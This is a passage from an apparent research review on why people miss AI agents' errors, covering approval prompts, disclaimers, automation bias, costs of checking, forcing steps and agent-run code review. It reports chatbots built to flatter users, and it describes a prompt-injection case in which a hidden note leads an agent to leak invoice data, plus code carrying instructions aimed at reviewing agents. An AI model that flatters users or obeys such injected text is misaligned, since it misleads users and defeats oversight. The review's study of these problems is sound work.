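*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Previews of edits and plans for a whole task give the user more information, but products use them for other decisions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluates five commercial agents and finds that the usual alternative to asking the user is to let another language model decide, often with little user control.

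A short command that the user can't interpret gives them no reason to pause, however rarely it appears. A caveat such as "some behaviour may be untested" has the same problem. People who ignore it after a week may have become habituated, or they may have realised on the first day that it gave them nothing to do.

### Disclaimers on AI answers

A disclaimer produced the best result in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. This is surprising because people should be especially likely to habituate to disclaimers, which repeat the same words on good and bad outputs. Besides the highlighting of uncertain words described earlier, the researchers tested two changes to a chatbot's advice. One was the disclaimer, a fixed reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem at hand. The other, which they called an implicit answer, removed the recommendation so that participants had to work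 it out from the reasoning.

The table shows the results on the law-school questions. A higher ratio means that people discriminated better between right and wrong advice.

| Version of the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62* |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
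| With implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the unchanged advice. The implicit answer had much the same effect as highlighting. It reduced over-reliance, but people also accepted less of the advice that would have helped them, though this second change was not significant. Only the disclaimer moved both rates in the right direction.

In the other task, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and no version of the advice significantly improved the ratio. Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio using three thresholds for how far someone had to move towards the chatbot's estimate to count as relying on it. On the strictest measure, people who saw the disclaimer seemed more wary in general. They adopted less bad advice (21%, compared with 32%) and perhaps less good advice (39%, compared with 47%, not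 a significant difference).

The disclaimer's success on the law-school questions may be due to chance. It was the only one of the researchers' twelve comparisons of the ratio, across both tasks, to reach significance, with a *p*-value of 0.04. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in twenty reaches significance by chance. The result also came from only two questions per person. If the effect is real, the study still can't show whether it survives repetition, because each participant saw the disclaimer only four times in about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as users learn to ignore the disclaimer, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users.

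A larger experiment found that people can take in a warning without changing their minds. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

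The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two more explicit labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out small benefits, because the margins of error allow for a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter.

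Habituation does not explain this result, because participants saw the label during a single conversation and their lower trust shows that many of them read it. More likely, knowing that a chatbot tends to flatter people did not help them work out whether it was flattering them this time. Similarly, knowing that agents make mistakes probably does not help a developer work out whether the refund code contains one.

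A disclaimer might even reassure people. In Todkar's small survey, one respondent said that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Moving the disclaimer or setting it in bold had no significant effect on how much influence people said it had. The survey can't show how common these responses are.

Vague disclaimers also repeat what most people already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy per cent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents marked the phrases they liked or found helpful in sample notices, and consistently rated wording such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly. They preferred instructions such as "double-check for accuracy", and some wanted to know how to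 check.

In the same survey, 890 people gave usable answers to an open question about whether they check AI output. About 75% said they did so at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. Those figures probably overstate what people do, since users in an observational study followed far fewer references than the figures would suggest. Some respondents said they had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the results, and others felt that checking defeated the purpose of using AI. About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, which offers little protection against errors that don't look suspicious.

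Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give clear advice on how to check instead of repeating vague warnings, although newcomers may need more reminders. The survey shows that people prefer this kind of wording, but it did not test whether they check more often when they see it. An instruction to double-check everything could become as familiar as the notice it replaced.

### Whether rare and specific warnings last

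Critics of this view reply that the evidence counts against frequent, uninformative warnings, and that a caveat can be infrequent and informative. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work. If users inevitably stopped reading an agent's prompts, their approval rate for plans should be similarly high.

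Plans differ from command prompts in several ways that might matter. They usually come up less often, describe the work in terms of what the user asked for, and let the user respond by asking for something different. The 39% shows that people often read plans closely enough to disagree with them, which the figures on command prompts don't show. It doesn't show that people found errors, because a user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind or forgetting to mention a requirement.

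Practitioners also say they pay closer attention to some requests than to others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they look harder at unexpected requests. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is a reason to doubt that people do this as reliably as they say.

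More specific choices may help. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) had 16 people use two kinds of permission prompt. One offered standing approval for an entire tool, such as sending any email. The other offered standing approval within named limits, such as searching only one folder, and reappeared when the agent went beyond them. Participants chose standing approval 3.5 times as often when it came with limits. They were willing to use the extra detail, but the study was too short to show whether they would still read the options after a month.

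*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides better evidence on how long a response can last. It describes an alert that appears when a doctor prescribes certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the body's breakdown of them. Doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant change over the period. By contrast, doctors overrode 88.2% of the alerts for very severe interactions.

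Doctors also continued to respond to the details of each case. They accepted 70% of alerts for patients who broke the drug down most slowly and 61% for those with a milder form of the problem. Nearly all the overrides were for patients who had taken such a drug before. For everyone else, doctors overrode 37 of 949 alerts. If doctors had been responding out of habit, their overrides would not have depended so closely on the patient's history.

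The alert appeared 2,361 times in five years, so individual doctors probably saw it rarely. They might not have kept responding to it if it had appeared every day. The yearly rates also combine many doctors, some of whom may have joined the hospital recently, so they can't show whether any one doctor became less attentive.

An agent could copy this pattern by raising fewer doubts and tying each one to something the developer can test, such as a refund issued after an invoice has closed. It would have to drop most of its weaker doubts without losing the ones that matter. How many false alarms people will tolerate depends on how often a flag turns out to be right. Acting on the caveat would also take more effort than acting on the drug alert, because a doctor can choose another painkiller, while the developer has to write a test, run it and interpret the result.

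## The view that people let the system's confidence replace their own checking

People who hold the third view worry less about ignored warnings than about a system's confidence, or merely its silence, which they argue can replace checks that people would otherwise have made. For example, an agent might change billing code and report that it did not check refunds, but sound certain about everything else. The developer tests refunds, finds that they work, and approves the change. But the agent also broke the code that calculates sales tax, and its report gave the developer no reason to check that code.

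### Missed events and wrong instructions

Much of the early evidence for automation bias comes from aviation. In a classic experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simplified aircraft on a computer. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

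Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave 88 correct prompts, missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Students with the aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it missed (omission errors), while students without it overlooked only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors), although the gauges or map contradicted them, and almost a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

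The students knew that the aid made mistakes, and even overestimated how many. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it really announced 94%. They still did not look at the gauges when it mattered. Students who made more errors agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task, but they answered that question afterwards, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

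In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. For half of the crews, the display added the word "Verify" to every instruction, which had no detectable effect on either kind of error. Adding a second crew member didn't help, and neither did training that told students they must verify every instruction. Training that described omission and commission errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.

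The word "Verify" was in effect a disclaimer, so its failure doesn't show that people would ignore a caveat about one particular instruction.

### Pilots, radiologists and physicians

Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all shut down an engine anyway. In a later questionnaire, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so anyone relying only on a survey would have concluded that they cross-checked.

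In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on this problem and found that people monitor an automated system poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of both experts and novices, and neither practice nor training reliably prevented it. Skitka's training was a partial exception, since it cut commission errors by about a third.

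Experience seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

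| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They had the mammogram in front of them throughout, so they did not need to search for contrary evidence.

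A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether language models cause the same problem. The physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. Those who received erroneous recommendations diagnosed less accurately than those who received error-free ones.

Both of these experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so part of the difference could come from good advice helping. Measuring the harm from bad advice requires a baseline of how people do with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that had this baseline. Correct AI recommendations helped them greatly, but wrong ones pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline, so some of them would evidently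 have reached the right answer without the AI.

These errors can arise in two ways. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls it weak automation bias when people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence they could easily have found. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. The difference matters when designing caveats. A caveat about refunds could help a developer who would otherwise never open the refund code, but it would do less for one who sees a refund fail and assumes the agent must have had a reason.

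### What people infer from silence

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing while it is quiet (a narrower sense of the word than in "over-reliance"). Frequent false alarms should reduce compliance because they give people a reason not to act when the alarm sounds, while missed dangers should reduce reliance because they make it unsafe to relax when it doesn't.

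Relaxing can be the right response. The drivers in the trial by Helldin and colleagues could safely look away from the road because the car's confidence display warned them in time. Skitka's students also relaxed, but their aid sometimes gave no alert when they needed to act.

When an agent flags some of its code as uncertain, developers may check the rest less carefully. If the agent flags two lines of the billing module, the developer may treat the other 300 as cleared, although the agent never claimed to have checked them. Some defects can't be flagged, because a flag has to be attached to a line of code and the defect is that the code is missing. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, by Spinellis, gives a missing handler or a missing test as an example of what reviewers overlook when automation fails to address a problem.

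There is little direct evidence that flags on a language model's output lead people to check less for themselves, though the worry is plausible. If they did, participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment should have been worse at catching errors in unhedged answers when other answers carried hedges. Instead, both groups that saw hedges did about as well on those errors as people who never saw a hedge, or better. Highlighting didn't make users of the SUV search tool check less either. On the easy choice, where the tool was usually right, people who saw highlighting asked follow-up questions at least as often as people who saw plain text.

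Those participants had little time to learn what a missing hedge meant, and in the medical experiment it meant nothing because the hedges were random. Skitka's students dealt with 100 events, and the aid announced nearly all of them. A developer who works with a reliable agent for months is more like those students. The harm from relying on the agent's flags depends on how many errors it leaves unflagged.

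### Catching the AI's confidence

Skitka's aid gave instructions without stating how sure it was. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI's stated confidence affects people's confidence in themselves. They asked 270 people to predict from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was a simple statistical model, not a language model. It was right 80% of the time and gave each prediction a confidence score, with an average score of 80.4%.

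Participants rated their confidence in each of their predictions. In the middle stage, they did so before seeing the AI's answer to that question, so they could not copy its confidence score. Even so, their average confidence moved towards the AI's, and it stayed closer after they no longer had the AI's help. Their accuracy did not change. Without help, they were right only about 64% of the time.

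For most people, this made their confidence a worse guide to their ability. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. In the first stage, people with higher confidence tended to be slightly more accurate, but the researchers detected no such relationship in the later stages.

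Every participant worked with the AI in the middle stage, so the experiment can't show how confidence would have changed with practice alone. But practice doesn't easily explain why participants' confidence shifted less toward the AI's when they learned after each question whether they had been right. By the last stage, those participants' confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Developers seldom get such prompt feedback on a review.

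In one version of the task, participants saw the AI's prediction and then made a final decision. Their average confidence in these decisions was within 3.0 percentage points of the AI's, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. This fits the third view well, because people seem to have adopted the AI's confidence along with its advice.

Another result fits this view less well. In the same version, people whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy accepted fewer of both the AI's right and wrong predictions. Li and colleagues suggest that these people stuck to their own answers because they had become more confident in themselves. Picking up confidence from an AI can therefore reduce over-reliance and still lead to worse decisions. The experiment did not measure checking, since participants had nothing to look up. A developer who becomes more confident in their own reviews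 might stop checking too soon, but that is a guess.

### Checking without catching the error

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people who accept a chatbot's wrong answers have often checked them, which is not what we would expect if confidence replaced checking. The study gave 199 people six factual questions, each shown beside a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads disease but doesn't eat people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India. Participants could question the chatbot, press a web-search button or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

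About 87% of participants checked in at least one of these ways. But that figure includes people who only asked the same chatbot again, and 28% never opened another source. Eighty-two people used ordinary web pages, as opposed to AI tools, to check every question, and 63 never used them to check. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources.

The researchers detected no difference in how often people checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers, so people were not directing their effort at the errors. A good uncertainty flag would help them do that, but the researchers did not test one because the chatbot's stated uncertainty never varied.

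Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers either. Yazan and colleagues think the chatbot's answer acted as an anchor, and people stopped searching once they found a page that agreed with it. The choice of wrong answers may also explain the result. The researchers had the chatbot give the misleading answers that turned up most often in search results, so a quick search could easily appear to confirm them. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason.

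Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with the neutral chatbot did, but they were no less likely to check. The effect on agreement was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.03), and warmth did not significantly lower accuracy on the same questions, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, an agent's manner could affect how people settle a conflict between sources without affecting whether they look at other sources, and a log of clicks would not show the effect.

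As in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, many people checked and still missed the error, so persuading them to check more often would not have been enough.

### When less checking is sensible

Experiments on automation bias concentrate on cases where the system is wrong, although most systems people use at work are right far more often. Someone who relies on such a system will sometimes accept an error but may still be using their time well.

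In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where its prompts were right and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. On those numbers, the aid was worth having unless each error it caused did nearly twice as much harm as each error it prevented. The students would have done better still if they had also watched their gauges, but they were also steering, and every glance took attention away from that.

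A check is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the effort the check takes.

Suppose a half-hour check costs $40 of a developer's time and catches 80% of errors. If a change could break refunds and cost the company $10,000, the check is worth doing whenever the chance of an error is above 0.5%. If the change only affects the layout of an internal page, where a mistake would cost $100, the check is worth doing only when the chance of an error is above 50%. If an agent is 98% sure of both changes, and its confidence is accurate, the developer has a good reason to skip checking the layout change but not the refund change.

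A confidence score is evidence only about *p*. The developer cannot use it to judge how much damage an error would do or how likely a check is to reveal the error. Automation bias is therefore a fault when people treat high confidence as enough to decide whether to check, or when that confidence is misplaced.

By this standard, the pilots who shut down an engine were at fault. Shutting down a healthy engine is dangerous, they had other indicators, and they themselves said that the message was not enough. The online participants are harder to judge. Yazan and colleagues offered £0.10 per question on top of an hourly rate, so spending ten minutes to catch one wrong answer might not have seemed worthwhile. Such a low-stakes experiment can show that people accept errors, but not that they would be as careless with their employer's billing system.

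The calculation also depends on the person who does the checking bearing the loss, which often isn't the case. Checking takes half an hour of the developer's time, but if an error gets through, customers go without their refunds and another team handles the complaints. Skipping the check can therefore be sensible for the developer but harmful overall, even if nobody has misjudged the agent.

People seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check independently. That could be automation bias, with people avoiding effort they ought to make, or a reasonable response to a higher *c*. Either way, the developer is less likely to test refunds if the caveat leaves them with half a day's work than if it comes with a test ready to run.

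## The view that checking must be made cheaper or compulsory

Suppose the developer reads the line about refunds, understands it, and approves the billing change anyway. People who hold the fourth view suggest that the check would have taken too long for what it was likely to find. Habit or trust in an agent that sounded sure of everything else could also explain the approval, but they consider their explanation simpler. If they are right, clearer statements of doubt won't help much, and either the agent has to make the check easier or the company has to require it.

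### When a caveat is not worth acting on

Suppose the developer's time costs $80 an hour and a refund error would cost the company $2,000. Setting up test accounts, issuing refunds and reading the results would take 90 minutes, or $120, and would reveal 80% of errors. Before reading the caveat, the developer puts the chance of an error at 2%, so the check would save 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $32 on average. After reading it, the developer puts the chance at 5%, which raises the average saving to $80. The caveat has told the developer something true and relevant, but the check would still cost $40 more than it saves on average.

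If the agent supplies a refund test that takes 15 minutes to run and interpret, the check costs $20 and is worth doing even at the original 2% chance of an error. The 90-minute check would have been worth doing only if the caveat had raised that chance above 7.5%.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people often choose to over-rely on AI, weighing the effort of checking its answer against the ease of accepting it. They tested this account with mazes. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance, and the researchers suspected this was because checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

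In five studies, a total of 731 participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

Highlighting made no difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because they took much more work to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned $0.50 instead of $0.01 for a correct one. In an exploratory version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

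The comparison between highlighting and written directions is the most relevant to caveats, because both gave the same information and only the effort differed. Contrary to one of the predictions, highlighting did not reduce over-reliance in medium-sized mazes. The researchers suggested afterwards that these mazes were not hard enough, but the account is difficult to refute if any null result can be explained this way.

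Mazes are also unusually easy to verify, because any route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct. By contrast, a refund test can pass even if some refunds don't work. The blue route was in effect a flag that was never wrong. An AI that could produce that route would have chosen a different exit.

### Evidence that takes less time to check

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tried to make it easier to check the work of web agents, which search sites and fill in forms for a user. These agents often give an answer with links and a log of their steps. In 96 tasks the researchers analysed, agents visited an average of 5.2 pages, of which only 2.2 mattered for verifying the answer. Links can also open without the agent's filters and search terms, so the user has to reconstruct the search.

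HANSEL selects the pages that matter and opens them live, with the filters in place and the relevant text highlighted. In one example, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched in Highland Park. The user could see the wrong location and correct it on the same page.

Fourteen people each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They judged four with HANSEL and the other four with an ordinary interface that had links and a log.

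| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct where the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Time per correctly completed task | 168 seconds | 130 seconds* |
| Perceived effort (1–7) | 4.39 | 2.89* |
| Confidence in the final answer (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The effort ratings, like the times, come only from tasks that participants completed correctly.

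HANSEL clearly saved time, but the evidence that it helped people catch errors is weak. Each accuracy figure comes from only 28 answers, so when the agent was wrong, the difference was 19 correct answers instead of 17. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Participants' confidence rose much more clearly, which is a concern because they still failed to correct about a third of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues saw some people check only whether the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were right.

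Participants also knew that a researcher was watching and had asked them to submit correct answers. The study therefore shows that HANSEL speeds up checks that people already intend to make. It did not test whether people who would otherwise skip a check will make it once it is quicker, which the fourth view also requires.

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to code. After an agent edits a program, Rasoi draws a map of the program's main parts and connections and colours whatever the agent added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it for a week on their own projects.

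One developer asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service more robust. The map showed an unexpected deletion. The agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another developer asked an agent to split a web app into modules, but the map showed no new parts. This developer became suspicious, ran the code and found it was broken.

Neither discovery required the agent to express doubt. If the agent's report mentioned only refunds, a map like this could still show that the agent had also changed the sales-tax code, though not whether the new tax calculation was right.

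The study had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors developers missed. Ten of the 12 developers said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues see this as the right kind of confidence for a reviewer. They may be right, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a silent defect were also confident in the finished work.

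### Arranging an approval screen by consequence

Sometimes people have all the facts they need but must do a lot of work to connect them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the user can spot the problem only by tracing where the file's contents came from.

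The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests were unsafe. The last two screens in the table contained the same facts. One listed the agent's actions in time order, while the other connected them to explain what approval would do, such as send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

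| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log by time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

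People who saw the facts arranged by consequence approved fewer unsafe requests and decided about five seconds faster than people who saw the log. They also approved slightly fewer safe requests. After statistical adjustment, the difference in unsafe approvals was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may have had no effect. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

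Most of the improvement came simply from showing people the facts. The short description took the least time to review and led to the most unsafe approvals. This does not count against the view that checks should be made easier, because a check has to be able to reveal the error, and even a careful reading of the short description would not have shown where the file's contents came from.

Real users would probably see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did. An arrangement that helps when half the requests are dangerous may help less when nearly all are routine and people have stopped reading closely.

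### Pauses that people cannot skip

People can still skip an easy check. Some designers therefore use cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they can accept an answer. Clinicians have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such steps on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. In some versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

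| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, though people without AI did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since only a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that losses on the right suggestions offset most of the gains on the wrong ones.

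One of the versions that showed advice immediately also stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. People did no better with this version than with the explanation alone, which is consistent with the fourth view. But there were also no significant differences among the three forcing steps, so the experiment may have been too small to detect differences between individual designs.

The forcing steps had drawbacks. The 30-second wait adds six and a half minutes to a set of 13 questions. People also found these versions more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The steps mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people's answers that were fully correct, including the replacement ingredient, rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

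Having developers write their own billing change before seeing the agent's would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but they could answer a question about its plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. Questions about what the plan assumed reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants found questions about what would happen if a step changed more helpful, so their preferences again didn't match what worked. Asking both kinds of question worked no better than asking about assumptions alone.

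Before showing any code for the billing change, the agent could ask the developer whether a refund should reduce a member's running total. This would take less than a minute and might expose a misunderstanding that a line-by-line review would miss.

People can also come to complete compulsory steps out of habit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text to get past them, and recommends using such steps only where people tend to over-rely on the agent. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest reserving them for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, and using the AI's uncertainty to help pick those cases. The agent's doubt about refunds would then trigger a required check, even if the developer never read the caveat.

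A well-timed stop can save time. If an agent makes a mistake on the third of 30 steps and nobody looks until the end, the user may have to redo almost everything. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules stops by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find an error and redo the work after it. In a test with 48 people, these stops cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred them. As in the HANSEL study, the participants' job was to find and correct the agent's mistakes, so the result is more about efficient checking than willingness to check.

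### Withholding doubtful code

*Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes HonestCoder, a system that withholds code when the underlying model's confidence seems low, so that developers can't approve it. HonestCoder has the model write 20 programs for the same request and measures how similar they are. If they are similar enough, it shows them to the developer. Otherwise, it displays a message saying that it cannot solve the problem.

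The researchers tested the method on short programming exercises with small models much weaker than current ones. On Python exercises, it gave a higher confidence score to a problem the model could solve than to one it couldn't 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reduced the number of wrong programs developers would see but also withheld some correct ones, and a stricter threshold withholds more of both.

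Agreement among attempts is an imperfect sign of correctness. If the model misunderstands refunds in the same way 20 times, its programs will agree and HonestCoder will show them. The researchers also did not test how developers respond. Someone who knows that the system withholds doubtful code might check the rest less carefully, which is the risk of silence according to the third view.

Withholding work also wastes more of it when the task is long. If an agent withholds a whole billing change because it doubts the refund code, the developer loses the sound parts too. The agent could instead deliver those parts and leave refunds switched off until someone has tested them. Ignoring the agent's warning would then delay refunds rather than break them.

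### Ending human code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, takes the argument furthest by proposing that agents replace people as the required reviewers of most code. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and agents now produce code faster than people can read it. If companies still require a person to approve every change, he argues, the queue will grow and reviewers will approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, so the company would pay for human review without getting its protection.

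A reviewing agent is fairly compared with the reviews people actually do, which are often poor. Monperrus cites research at Microsoft that concluded code reviews seldom find deep errors of logic. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues left most of the silent defects unfixed. An agent could miss many defects and still do better than these reviewers. It can also read the whole program, run tests and review every change without getting tired.

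Automated checks have worked well on narrower problems. The system that supplied the consequence statements in Hossain and colleagues' study could also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 simulated attacks on each of two small models, it cut the runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the system in use, each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

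However, that system checked actions against a restriction the user had stated, while a code reviewer often has to work out what the user wanted. Monperrus presents no new experiment. His main evidence of agents' ability is that they resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. This measures how well agents fix reported problems, but a reviewer has to find problems that nobody has noticed. He also cites studies in which language models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained people.

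Monperrus's proposal assumes that the reviewing agent won't repeat the writing agent's mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain an error and the reviewer catches 90% of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the writing agent's, five faulty changes get through. But if 20 of the 50 errors come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, all 20 get through, along with three of the other 30. Monperrus recognises this risk and recommends using several reviewers built on different models. That would help when one model makes mistakes that the others don't, but not if the company's written requirements never mention refunds, because every model would be missing the same information.

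He also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and that no defence fully solves this. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer. They would also handle changes whose correctness depends on requirements no agent has seen, and step in whenever an agent reports that it is unsure.

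The proposal therefore relies more heavily on stated uncertainty than ordinary review does. A developer who reviews every change might find an error that the agent did not flag. If people see only the changes that agents flag or company rules mark as risky, nobody looks at the rest. Monperrus accordingly wants reviewing agents to abstain when they don't know, and to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right. But an agent that lacks information about how the company handles refunds may have no reason to report uncertainty, so someone still has to decide what the billing system should do and make sure the agents have that information.

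## How accurate the flags must be to help

If flags lead a developer to inspect the marked lines closely and the rest of the code less than before, the developer will find more errors only if enough of the errors are in the marked lines.

### The break-even point

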